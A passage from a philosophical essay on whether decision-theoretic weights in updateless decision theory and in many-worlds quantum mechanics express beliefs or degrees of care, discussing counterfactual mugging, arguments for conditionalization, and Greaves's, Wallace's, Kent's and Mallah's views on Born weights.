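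The theorem also leaves open what the weights represent. Demski points out that we can replace the worlds with people. The proof then shows that if a group's policy can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. These weights measure how much each person counts in the group's decisions and aren't beliefs about which person exists. Demski warns that the shared mathematics doesn't make the two kinds of weight the same, but the example shows that a weighted sum can make sense when its weights aren't credences.

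### Whether belief and value are still distinct

In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant comes close to concluding that there is no real difference between believing in a world and caring about it. He describes a coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads and says that he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads, so he would rather win a dollar on heads than on tails. One reader replied that anybody who confused probabilities with values would lose a lot of poker games. Another agreed that the two are very different in everyday life, where causes and effects connect them in complicated ways, but thought the distinction becomes arbitrary for whole universes that can't affect each other.

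The mathematics leaves open whether belief and value are distinct. Similarly, a rectangle has a width even if we know only its area and can't work the width out. To conclude that belief and value aren't distinct, we would also need to assume that there is nothing more to them than the choices they produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think of preferences as judgments that explain people's choices, rather than as the choices themselves. Traders who use a risk-neutral measure also distinguish the weight they put on a crash from how likely they think it is.

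People who want to keep the distinction can appeal to evidence other than choices. Most simply, we can ask Mr. Smith about the operation. We can also check whether the things he calls 50 per cent likely happen about half the time. He himself can introspect, which Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in an earlier version of their notes, mention as one way an agent's evidence about itself differs from an observer's. All this is good evidence about a surgeon's opinion of an operation. It is much weaker evidence about a prior over complete histories, because hardly anybody has a definite feeling of confidence about those to report, and we observe only one history.

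We can't tell Ann and Beth apart by watching them learn. Suppose they see the barometer fall, which is four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't. Ann's weight on rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and Beth's from 0.8 to about 0.94. For both of them, the possible gain from the umbrella now counts ten times as much as the possible loss, up from two and a half times, so they still make the same choices. The barometer gave them a reason to expect rain but no reason to care more about it, so the change in their weights looks like a change of belief. But this doesn't tell us what their weights measured before they looked.

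An updateless agent's weights never change in this way. If beliefs must respond to evidence, the weights aren't the agent's current beliefs, although they could still record its initial ones, as they do for Meacham. This gives the concern reading some support, but the reading still faces a version of Savage's problem. A caring weight of 0.8 on a world has a definite meaning only if we can compare utilities in that world with utilities elsewhere. Supporters of the reading can stipulate that equally good lives have the same utility in every world, in which case Ann and Beth differ in how much they care about the two worlds. Without such a stipulation, Ann and Beth would care about everything to the same extent, and their different weights would only be different ways of representing that concern.

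## Updating as ceasing to care about excluded worlds

Agents that update and agents that don't usually do the same things. A short derivation shows why, and when they act differently.

### When updating is harmless

Suppose that the agent makes one observation in each world, and that its policy doesn't influence which observation this is. We can then group the worlds by what the agent observes in them and add up the value of a policy one group at a time:

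V(π) = Σ_o Σ_{w in o} c(w) · u(w, π)

The outer sum runs over the possible observations, and the inner sum runs over the worlds in which the agent observes o. If payoffs are separable, meaning that what happens in a world depends only on the act the agent takes after its observation in that world, we can replace u(w, π) with u(w, a), where a is the act the policy assigns to o. Each inner sum then depends on only one act, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately.

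Let C(o) be the total weight of the worlds in group o. Dividing the group's sum by C(o) gives

Σ_{w in o} [c(w) / C(o)] · u(w, a)

The fractions c(w) / C(o) are the weights the agent would have after updating on o. Dividing by C(o) doesn't change which act is best, because C(o) is the same positive number whatever the agent does. An agent that updates on o and then maximizes expected utility therefore chooses the act that the best policy assigns to o.

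The walker who puts 0.6 on rain and 0.4 on dry weather now looks at the sky before leaving. Her weights are 0.5 on a grey sky with rain, 0.1 on a grey sky without rain, 0.1 on a blue sky with rain and 0.3 on a blue sky without rain. As before, taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| Sky | Act | Group's sum | Sum divided by group's weight |
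|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (weight 0.6) | Take umbrella | 3 | 5 |
| Grey (weight 0.6) | Leave umbrella | 1 | 1.67 |
| Blue (weight 0.4) | Take umbrella | 2 | 5 |
| Blue (weight 0.4) | Leave umbrella | 3 | 7.5 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella under a grey sky and leave it under a blue one, which is worth 3 + 3 = 6. A walker who sees a grey sky can compare 3 with 1, or she can update and compare 5 with 1.67. She can leave the blue-sky worlds out because they add the same 3 to her total whatever she does under a grey sky. She can set their weight to zero as a shortcut even if she still cares about them.

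Philosophers know a version of this result as an argument for updating. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, imagines an agent who will learn one of several mutually exclusive facts and then face a decision. The agent uses her prior to compare rules for revising her credences by how good she expects the resulting decisions to be. If each rule gives a single response to each fact, conditioning does at least as well as any other rule in every decision problem, and strictly better in some. Pettigrew traces the theorem to Savage, to I. J. Good and to Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976). The argument assumes separable payoffs because Pettigrew defines the value of a rule in a world as the utility, in that world, of the option the agent chooses with the credences she has there. This definition excludes cases in which her payoff depends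 on what she would have chosen after learning something else.

Pettigrew also discusses a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, which concerns accuracy instead of practical benefit. It assumes a scoring rule under which any set of credences has the highest expected score when those same credences are used to calculate the expectation. Conditioning then has a higher expected score, calculated with the prior, than any other updating rule. Here too, the score in a world depends only on the credences the person adopts in that world.

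An updateless agent can get the benefit of both theorems without changing its weights. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent forecasts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and a logarithmic rule scores the forecasts. The agent gives equal weight to every possible order of draws. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, so the agent starts with 1/2, then forecasts 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An updating agent would make the same forecasts, but the updateless agent still gives every order its original weight, including those the draws have ruled out.

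### Where the shortcut fails

In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes Omega's request only in the tails world. Grouping worlds by observation therefore puts the heads world in a different group, but the payoff there still depends on what the agent would do if it received the request. This means that payoffs are not separable across the groups. An agent that stops caring about the heads world when it sees tails ignores a payoff that depends on its choice, so it refuses to pay when it would otherwise have paid.

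We can try to repair the shortcut by making the heads world consistent with what the agent observes. Omega might make its prediction by imagining the agent in such detail that the imagined agent also observes a request for $100. An agent that receives the request then can't tell whether it is the real agent in the tails world or the imagined one in the heads world. If it thinks these are equally likely and cares about the real agent's money in either case, it pays even though it updates, because the request no longer excludes heads.

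Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) examines such cases and compares two standards for judging whether a decision problem describes the agent's situation to it fairly. The stricter standard requires the agent to have accurate credences about whether it is real or imagined, which favours theories that update. The looser one lets Omega consider what the agent would do after an observation that never happens, which favours the updateless theory. Demski prefers the looser standard because it seems to cover more cases, though he could imagine deciding that the two are equally general. The repair also depends on how Omega makes its predictions. If Omega deduces the agent's answer from a proof about the agent's design, perhaps nobody observes the request in the heads world, and updating on the request still excludes that world.

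The standard arguments for updating don't help the updating agent here, because they judge updating from the standpoint of the prior. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still wants to carry out the plan it made for that observation. Economists often combine this with a condition called consequentialism, under which a choice after an observation doesn't depend on what would have happened in the worlds the observation excludes. Galanis (2019) notes in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates can satisfy both, but this is true only if payoffs are separable. In counterfactual mugging, dynamic consistency requires the agent to pay and consequentialism requires it to refuse.

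A defender of refusing could say that people needn't stick to their earlier plans. That is a reasonable position, but it weakens the case for updating in general. The theorems about expected benefit and accuracy show that it is best to plan to condition. We need a further premise to conclude that someone who has just learned something should actually condition. According to Pettigrew, the most common choice is that rational people carry out such plans, a premise he has rejected in other work. Applied to plans for action, the same premise implies that the agent should pay Omega. Anyone who rejects it needs some other reason to condition, such as the view that credences should fit the evidence a person has now.

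### Learning or a change of values

Before the toss, the agent would give up a dollar in the tails world for anything more than a dollar in the heads world. After it sees tails and updates, it wouldn't give up a cent in the tails world for a million dollars in the heads world. If it knew all about the game beforehand, seeing the coin taught it nothing about how Omega behaves or what money is worth. Only the rate at which it trades one world against the other changed in its calculation, and on the concern reading this rate is the ratio of its caring weights. On that reading, the agent has stopped caring about the heads world, which it used to care about as much as the tails world.

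Dai describes an agent that works this way in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, its utility function changes, and it no longer cares about anybody who hasn't made the same observation. Dai changes the utilities rather than the weights, but the agent makes the same choices either way. He suggests that this process might be one way humans come to have selfish values. He also points out that such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and is not reflectively consistent, meaning it would want to change how it makes decisions if it thought about it.

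An updating agent would pay to avoid the change. Suppose Omega offers to ask its question before showing the agent the coin, and to collect the $100 only if the coin lands tails. If asked early, the agent says yes, which is worth $4,950 by its weights at that time. If asked after it has seen the coin, it says no and gets nothing. It would therefore pay Omega up to $4,950 to be asked early. According to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, agents with this kind of inconsistency have an incentive to modify themselves. An updating agent that foresaw the game and could rewrite its decision procedure would make sure it kept counting the heads world.

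This argument shows that the agent has a reason to prevent the change before the toss, but not that it is making a mistake afterward. A teenager who adores a band might gladly sign a contract that forces her to attend its concerts for the rest of her life, but at forty she could reasonably think she had grown out of it. Similarly, an updating agent that has seen tails understands why its earlier self would have wanted it to pay, but no longer shares the concern behind that wish. Unlike the teenager, the agent knows in advance how its concerns will change, because it follows a rule that makes it stop caring about any world it finds itself outside. This knowledge makes the change easier to prevent, but it doesn't settle which of the two selves is right.

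The argument also supports less than a fully updateless theory. Suppose an agent has always updated, but on Monday it rewrites itself so that it will never update again. If Omega tosses a coin on Tuesday and it lands tails, the agent pays. If Omega instead tossed the coin on Sunday and the agent saw it land tails, the agent refuses to pay, because by Monday it gave heads no weight and had no reason to restore that weight. The incentive to modify itself only gives the agent a reason to freeze its current weights, whereas the updateless theory requires weights from before any observation.

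Dai wondered whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them to an earlier state, or keep a way of deciding that looks irrational. In a later comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he said his view was essentially unchanged. An agent that rewinds must also decide how far, a problem Cole Wyeth raises in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). On the strongest version of the theory, an agent should keep every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it was created. It would then have to choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth doubts that this is sensible.

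An agent's concern for excluded worlds could also fall without disappearing. Suppose that after seeing tails, it cares half as much about the heads world as about the tails world. It still pays Omega, because half of $10,000 is far more than $100. It would refuse if the prize were $150, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay for any prize above $100. With Nesov's original numbers, the agent refuses only if it cares less than a hundredth as much about the heads world as about its own, so only a nearly absolute preference for its own world would justify refusing.

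### Caring only about the actual world

People who think the agent should refuse can deny that it ever cared about the heads world. Perhaps it only ever wanted money in the actual world, and before the toss it didn't know which world that was. A woman meeting her sister's train may watch platform 3 until she reads that the train will arrive at platform 5. She leaves because she has learned where her sister will be, and her values stay the same. If the agent is like her, its weights were credences all along, and seeing the coin was ordinary learning.

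This is a natural way to describe what most of us do, but it doesn't remove the instability. Before the toss, an agent that cares only about the actual world also expects to be $4,950 richer there if it is going to pay when asked, so it will want to bind itself to paying. After the toss it will want to refuse. It can say without contradiction that its goal was the same both times and that it knew less before the toss. But it still has to accept that it will sometimes pay to avoid being guided by its own future knowledge.

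Demski's *Coherent Care* offers a different way to let the agent refuse. It treats an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose, much as a shark's skin, teeth and search for food all serve the same animal. Good advice shouldn't set the parts of one agent against each other, which is a reason to reject advice that puts the agent before the toss in conflict with the agent after it. But a common purpose doesn't require every decision to use the same weighted sum. Demski suggests that an agent can be uncertain about what it values, and that what it values may depend on how the world turns out.

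He makes this more precise by dividing the possible worlds into groups, each representing something the agent might turn out to care about. A policy is acceptable if no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, the agent must maximize a single weighted sum, as in the ordinary updateless theory, and so must pay Omega. If heads and tails are in separate groups, paying is better for one group and refusing is better for the other, so the agent may refuse. The agent wants money in the real world, so while it was uncertain how the coin fell, it was also uncertain which world's money it valued. On this proposal, seeing the coin can change what the agent acts on without changing its values, because the agent learns something about what those values are.

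The agent isn't always free to update, however. Suppose Omega plays the game in both directions with a single toss. Whichever way the coin lands, it asks for $100, and it also pays out $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. An agent that updates on the coin sees that paying won't change what it would have done on the other side, so it refuses either way and gets nothing. (It might still pay if it took its answer on one side as evidence of its answer on the other.) Always refusing is worse for both groups, so Demski's condition rules it out even if heads and tails are separate. A common objection to not conditioning is that somebody can lead the agent into choices that leave it worse off in every possible world, but in this game that happens to the agent that conditions.

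Demski says he hasn't completely worked out the picture and isn't certain of the details. He expects that an agent could update completely if the worlds were divided finely enough, but the game played in both directions shows that the condition as stated can't allow this. The proposal also includes no rule for dividing the worlds. An agent that puts heads and tails in separate groups may refuse Omega while an agent that puts them together may not, and only their values seem to provide a basis for choosing between them.

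### Whether "should I update?" is a real question

An updateless agent responds to what it observes, but it has no separate step at which its weights change. Its policy can be to carry an umbrella under a grey sky, to forecast red with a probability of 4/9, and to answer "tails" when somebody asks how the coin fell. One could conclude that "should I update?" is an empty question for such an agent, because choosing the best policy already settles how it will respond to every observation, including what it will say and how it will bet. Writing down a new set of weights as well would not change those responses.

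Wyeth thinks there is a real question here about what to believe. In his view, a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. He isn't very worried about this for agents that update, because he expects reasonable priors to converge in practice as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent lacks this protection. The danger is greater if it also keeps its first opinions about mathematics, as some versions of the theory require, since it might then follow a bad strategy forever because of one early mistake in a calculation. Wyeth suggests that an agent should instead commit to policies using everything it knows at the time.

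The derivation from separable payoffs limits this objection. Suppose an agent starts nearly certain that a coin is biased towards heads, then sees a thousand tosses split about evenly. If it gave some weight to the coin being fair, its best policy is to bet on the next toss much as an updating agent with the same prior would. Payoffs must be non-separable for a bad prior to do lasting damage that updating would have prevented. For example, the agent that gave half its weight to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, still refuses after meeting Omega.

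If this agent's weights are beliefs, it is making a mistake, because it is acting on a belief it knows to be false. If they are degrees of concern, it has made no factual error. It can agree with Wyeth that No-mega isn't coming and still refuse to pay, because it cares as much about what No-mega would have paid as about what Omega would have paid. More evidence that No-mega's world isn't actual would not be enough to change its mind, so Wyeth would have to argue that it should care less about that world.

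## Concern for the branches of a quantum multiverse

Omega's heads world may not exist, and nothing about it determines how much weight the agent should give it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, all the alternatives exist, and the theory assigns a number to each. Some philosophers think an agent should use this number to decide how much to care about each alternative.

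### Branching and Born weights

Suppose Alice is about to measure the spin of an atom, which can turn out to be up or down. Quantum mechanics describes the atom beforehand as a sum of two components, for example

√0.9 (up) + √0.1 (down)

The numbers √0.9 and √0.1 are amplitudes. The same equations apply to the measuring device and to Alice herself, and if nothing interrupts them, they turn this state into

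√0.9 (up, dial reads up, Alice sees up) + √0.1 (down, dial reads down, Alice sees down)

In the usual textbook account, the state then collapses, meaning one component survives at random and the other disappears. Everett dropped the collapse, so both remain. Decoherence, which results from contact with the surroundings, stops them from noticeably affecting each other, and each continues like an ordinary history in which the measurement had a single result. These histories are called branches. A branch's Born weight is the square of its amplitude. Here the weights are 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. The textbook account treats Born weights as the probabilities of the results. This is the Born rule, and experiments agree with it very well.

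If Alice believes Everett, however, she is sure that the dial will read up in one branch and down in another, so it is unclear what the 90 per cent chance is a chance of. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, separates two difficulties. The incoherence problem is how it can make sense to speak of probability when every result occurs. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities should equal the Born weights rather than, say, a half for each result.

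### Greaves's caring measure

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that it isn't a chance of anything. Alice knows the initial state and the equations, so she knows that she will see up and that she will see down. A different successor sees each result, so nobody will see both. She has nothing left to be uncertain about, but she still has to decide what to do.

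The answer assumes that being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological continuity. Both successors are continuous with Alice, so both are her future selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such continuity is what matters in survival. If he is right, Alice's reason to care about each successor is the same as our reason to care about the one future self we each think we have.

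This doesn't tell her how to weigh one successor against the other. In Greaves's example, somebody who hates olives must decide before the measurement whether to sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor has to eat olives and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and let c be the share of her concern that goes to the spin-down successor. Signing is worth c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1, so she should sign if c is more than a half. If she cares in proportion to the Born weights in Alice's experiment, c is 0.1, so signing is worth −0.8 and she shouldn't sign.

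This is an ordinary expected-utility calculation with degrees of care in place of probabilities. Greaves defines the degrees by the bets an agent would accept. If Alice gives the spin-up successor 0.9 of her concern, she will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in the spin-up branch. At that price the spin-up successor gains 10 cents and the other loses 90, which balance when weighted by her concern (0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90). Someone who believed in collapse and thought spin-up 90 per cent likely would pay the same price. Greaves calls Alice's 0.9 a degree of concern because there is nothing for Alice to be uncertain about. Greaves doesn't mind if people call it a probability, since she thinks probability is defined by its role in guiding action.

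### Whether Alice should feel uncertain

Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics, had argued that Alice should feel uncertain even though she knows all the physics. He considered whether she should expect to experience nothing, both results at once, or just one result without knowing which. Expecting nothing would be absurd, since surviving twice is not death, and no successor experiences both results, so she should expect one result and be unsure which. In 2002, Wallace thought this argument had essentially resolved the incoherence problem.

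According to Greaves, the argument leaves out the possibility that Alice should expect to see each result, through different successors. Alice can be uncertain only if there is some fact that she doesn't know. In asking "Which one will be me?" she assumes that she has a single successor, just as someone who asks "Where exactly is the electron?" assumes that the electron has an exact location. If the assumption is false, she should drop the question. The physicist Adrian Kent rejects the many-worlds interpretation but agrees with Greaves on this point. In *One world versus many* (2009), he points out that the state before the measurement contains only one Alice, and that nothing in the mathematics corresponds to an Alice who will see up, so anyone who wants such an Alice has to add her to the physics.

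Greaves and Kent seem right about this, given the view of personal identity that Saunders and Greaves share. But after the branching and before anyone reads the dial, each of Alice's successors knows that both branches exist and doesn't know which one she is in. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) cites Sebens and Carroll for the view that her credences at that point should follow the Born weights. One could then argue that Alice should plan now for whatever her successors would want to do while they are uncertain. Greaves thinks this argument works but hides the real explanation, which is that the person with the form refuses to sign because she cares more about one successor than the other, not because both will briefly be uncertain.

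### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

So far, Alice could distribute her concern however she liked. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that any rational agent who accepts the many-worlds interpretation lacks this freedom and must act as if the Born rule were true. Wallace then made Deutsch's assumptions explicit and improved the proof. Greaves points out that this is a strong conclusion. If Deutsch is right, rational people who know the quantum state must agree on how much weight to give each branch, whereas Savage's theory lets them disagree about the probability of rain even when they have the same evidence.

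In Greaves's reconstruction, the proof makes three assumptions about the agent. First, she satisfies ordinary axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and dominance (she prefers an act that is at least as good in every branch and better in some). Second, her preferences concern physical situations, so two mathematical descriptions of the same situation have the same value for her (Physicality). Third, she is indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity on the same state if the payoffs are the same (measurement neutrality).

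The proof starts with equal amplitudes. The easiest version to follow is in *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace no longer vouches for. Suppose up and down each have a Born weight of 1/2. Game 1 pays Alice a prize if the result is up, and game 2 pays the same prize if it is down. Immediately after the payment, a machine erases all traces of the result. Whichever game she plays, she ends up with a branch of weight 1/2 that contains the prize and a branch of weight 1/2 that doesn't, and the final physical state is the same in both games. Under an assumption Wallace calls preparation indifference, Alice values two futures equally if they are the same from some time before she can spend the prize. She is therefore indifferent between the two games with erasure. She doesn't mind the erasure itself, so she is also indifferent between the games without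 it, and must care equally about the two branches.

Similar arguments from symmetry fail in a single world, because only one result happens. Anyone who knew which would happen would bet on it, however symmetrical the coin. When both happen, there is no such fact to break the symmetry. The erasure might itself cause some branching, so Wallace assumes that Alice doesn't mind branching that brings no reward or punishment to any of her successors. He calls this constancy, or branch indifference.

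For unequal weights, suppose that up has a Born weight of 1/3 and down has 2/3. Before measuring anything, Alice can link the atom to a second system with three distinguishable states, A, B and C. She arranges this so that up goes with A, and down goes with an equal mixture of B and C. The combined state then has three components:

√(1/3) (up, A) + √(1/3) (down, B) + √(1/3) (down, C)

Alice now reads the second system. The three branches have equal amplitudes, and the symmetry argument extends to any number of such branches, so she must give each a third of her concern. Down occurs in two of them and therefore gets 2/3. Reading the second system also measures the atom's spin, since A means up, and B and C both mean down. By Physicality, it makes no difference which description we use. By measurement neutrality, Alice must have the same preferences if she measures the spin directly, without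 the second system. She must therefore give down 2/3 of her concern in that case too, although it may then occur in only one branch.

The same method works for any fractional weights. If one result has weight m/n and a prize worth v₁, and the other has a prize worth v₂, Alice can split them into m and n − m parts of equal weight, so the gamble is worth [m·v₁ + (n − m)·v₂] / n. A further step extends this to weights that aren't fractions.

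### The weak assumption

Measurement neutrality seems harmless, since people don't usually care how a measuring device works as long as it works. It also seems right if Alice is uncertain in the way Saunders described. Dividing the down result into B and C then only gives her two ways to get the same prize, and she doesn't care which one occurs.

On Greaves's reading, the two procedures can leave Alice with different successors. If we picture branches as countable, the direct measurement gives her two, one of whom sees down, and the indirect one gives her three, two of whom see down. Somebody who cares about her future selves might care how many there are and what proportion are happy. Insisting that she shouldn't simply assumes that she is wrong. Greaves therefore concedes that her account removes much of the intuitive support for measurement neutrality. She still believes the principle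 because it follows from the Born rule, which she accepts, but that reason won't persuade anybody who doubts the rule.

Even the symmetry argument may work only for people who already accept the Born rule. The philosopher Huw Price reaches this conclusion in *Probability in the Everett World* by imagining a Heretic who knows that up and down have equal Born weights but treats them as 1/3 and 2/3. She prefers game 2, which pays on down, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win it as game 1. She has this preference even though she would be just as happy to win either game and won't be able to tell, after the erasure, which one she played.

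If Greaves is right that nobody is uncertain, though, the Heretic can't say that she is more likely to win game 2. She has to care twice as much about a successor who wins by way of down, even though that successor and the whole final state are physically the same as they would have been after game 1. People often care about how something came about, so this isn't a contradiction. But it makes her stranger than Price suggests, and on the concern reading the symmetry argument seems stronger than the step to unequal weights.

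Greaves would accept the Born rule as more or less a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of plausible alternatives. She compares it with ordinary self-interest. If my future self is only a later person who is suitably continuous with me, somebody could ask why I should look after him in particular. I may have no answer that would convince someone who didn't care, but this doesn't usually make us doubt that looking after ourselves is rational. Justifying the use of probability is not obviously easier in a single world. Saunders, in *What is Probability?*, says we are sure that our expectations should match objective chances but can't say why.

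Kent finds it strange for a physical theory to determine what rational agents care about. If a theory can do this without further justification, he argues, it could just as well require them to use negative weights. The comparison with chance shows that this lack of justification isn't unique to many worlds, but it doesn't show that rational agents must care about branches in proportion to their Born weights. Someone who cares differently may therefore not be making a mistake.

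### Counting branches

Wallace shows that the most natural alternative, caring equally about every branch because all are equally real, leads to problems even in an imaginary universe where branches are easy to count. Suppose a coin toss splits the universe into a heads branch and a tails branch, and a second toss then splits only the heads branch. The first toss produces two branches, so heads should get 1/2. If a single event instead splits the universe into the same three final branches at once, each should get 1/3, so heads should get 2/3. After erasure the two processes leave the same branches, so an agent who satisfies preparation indifference must treat them alike. She could try to avoid this conflict by counting only the final branches, but where branching never stops, there are none, and she would have to predict all the branching in the rest of the universe's history before deciding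 anything.

Born weights avoid the contradiction because a branch's weight equals the sum of the weights of the branches it splits into. If heads has a weight of 1/2 and splits in two, the later branches might have weights of 1/4 each, while a three-way split into equal parts gives each branch 1/3. These are different physical states, so an agent can value them differently.

Equal care faces a more basic difficulty in quantum mechanics. Greaves and Wallace both argue that branches have no definite number. Decoherence only roughly determines how to divide the quantum state into branches, so we can divide it more or less finely. A slightly different division can greatly change how many branches contain down but barely change their total Born weight. Branching also happens continuously, not in separate steps. The rule to care equally about each branch therefore gives Alice no definite instructions.

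This is a strong reply to people who want to count branches, but it doesn't show that Alice should care about Born weights. Wallace himself raises a doubt about them by imagining a universe where every branch has an exact weight that its inhabitants can read from a dial. Nobody would have any reason to care about the reading on their own dial, so it is hard to see why their earlier selves should have cared. He answers that such a dial is impossible in quantum mechanics because there are no precise branches, and we can only speak of the weight of an event, such as Alice seeing down. Even without the dial, Alice can still ask why the weight of an event should matter to her.

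### Counting memories

Kent suggests counting successors instead of branches. If people in different branches have the same memories, Alice could count them as one successor. Suppose she does an experiment with three possible results, then does a second experiment with two possible results only if she gets result 1. She might give 1/3 of her concern to each result of the first experiment, then divide the share for result 1 equally between the two successors who remember doing the second. Those two would get 1/6 each, and the other two successors would get 1/3 each. The table compares these shares with the Born weights when result 1 has a weight of 0.8, results 2 and 3 have 0.1 each, and the two results of the second experiment have equal weights.

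| What the successor remembers | Born weight | Equal care for final successors | Kent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1, then result A | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Result 1, then result B | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Result 2 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Result 3 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Kent claims only that this rule is consistent and no more absurd than caring by Born weight, not that Alice must follow it. He grants that it would be hard to apply, since cosmic rays and other quantum events constantly disturb people's brains and create successors with slightly different minds. But an aim can be rational even if nobody can carry it out exactly. For example, parents may want to treat all their children equally and all their grandchildren equally, but they would have to make further decisions to turn these aims into a will.

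The rule makes Alice's concern depend on how much detail she sees, and when. If her dial has one reading for up and two for down, she will have three successors with different memories, and down will get 2/3 of her concern, rather than the 1/2 it would get with one reading for each. A manufacturer could therefore change how much she cares about a result by printing a finer scale. Alice might accept this if she thinks that a different memory makes a different person, but most people would probably see it as a reason to look for another rule.

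### Counting conscious life

Jacques Mallah agrees with Greaves that Alice's preferences, not uncertainty, should determine how she weighs her successors. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Mallah (2008) proposes that she should care more about some branches because they contain more consciousness, which he compares to caring more about a larger group of people. The weights would then be a kind of headcount, and an agent who used them could care equally about everyone.

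On this view, the total amount of consciousness can change. Mallah imagines that Bob can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Each copy would rather have the million, but Bob might reasonably choose to split, because there would be twice as much of his life. Wallace's later version of the proof assumes diachronic consistency, which roughly means that Alice must prefer whatever her successors in every branch will prefer. Mallah replies that this is reasonable only if the total can't change, and that Born weight is one of the few quantities in quantum mechanics whose total can't, so Wallace is assuming what he set out to prove.

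Wallace and Mallah disagree in the same way about a joke rule by the philosopher David Albert, which multiplies each branch's Born weight by the agent's body mass in that branch, because there is "more of him" where he is heavier. Wallace objects that such an agent would want his successors in good branches to gain weight, although the successors would be indifferent to it. Mallah answers that if heavier people really had more consciousness, the successors would want to gain weight too.

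Mallah's proposal explains why Alice should care unequally, which Greaves more or less takes as a basic principle. But Mallah can't yet say how much consciousness a branch contains. He would like to count how many times the quantum state carries out the computations that make up a mind, but he admits that nobody knows how to do this properly or whether the result would match the Born weights. If it didn't match, he would conclude that the many-worlds interpretation in its usual form was false.

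### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled the matter. In *Against Many Worlds* (2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that supporters of the many-worlds interpretation must assume the Born rule, deduce it or infer it from evidence, and that all three approaches face fundamental obstacles.

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends assuming the Born rule. Believers in collapse also add the rule to their theory without deriving it, so he thinks it is unfair to demand more of Everett. He takes the probabilities to concern which result a future observer will find in her own record. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players, one each. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a one-in-four chance of getting it. Baxter admits that the players are already different people before the deal, whereas Alice's successors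 all come from one Alice. Greaves and Kent rely on this difference, so the analogy is unlikely to persuade them. Baxter argues that probability doesn't require a separate earlier person for every later one. According to Baxter, Barrett (2025) disagrees and adds "many threads" to make sense of probabilities about the future.

Other authors want to derive the weights from physics. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) presents a theorem that picks out the Born weights by requiring weights to remain stable when we divide records more finely. The theorem strengthens the case that no other weight is available, but it isn't about rational choice, so it doesn't give Alice a reason to care about branches according to this one. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) considers a theory in which each branch contains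 many separate worlds. Counting worlds then agrees with the Born rule even though counting branches doesn't. If this theory were true, Alice could care equally about every world and end up with the Born weights. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) also looks for a basis for probability in what physically exists, and suggests that the usual mathematics may lack some of the necessary structure.

Alice would sign the same forms and buy the same tickets whether Baxter or Greaves is right. On Baxter's view, the Born weights are probabilities, and she can care equally about all her successors. Greaves holds that she has no such probabilities before the measurement and cares about her successors unequally.

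### Branches outside one's own future

Greaves's caring measure differs from an updateless agent's weights because it covers only the agent's own future. Suppose Omega plays its game with a quantum coin that has equal Born weights for heads and tails. Before the toss, Alice gives each successor half of her concern, so agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 to her. After the toss, the successor who sees tails knows that somebody very like her lives in the heads branch, but that person is not her future self. Greaves says that each successor is continuous with the earlier Alice but not with the other successor. If the tails successor cares only about her own future, she gives the heads branch no weight and, unlike an updateless agent, refuses to pay.

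Alice could use the Born weights from quantum mechanics as her weights, but only when the alternatives are branches. In Nesov's original puzzle, the Born weight of heads is close to zero, so an agent that cared about branches in proportion to their Born weight would have almost no reason to pay, even if it cared about branches outside its own future. An agent that gives the heads world a weight of one half must get that number from somewhere else.

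## Concern for simple worlds in a mathematical multiverse

Born weights compare branches that obey the same laws of physics. If worlds with other laws also exist, or worlds where Omega's deterministic coin landed heads, an updateless agent needs another way to weight them. The most popular proposal is to give more weight to simpler worlds.

### Every structure or every program

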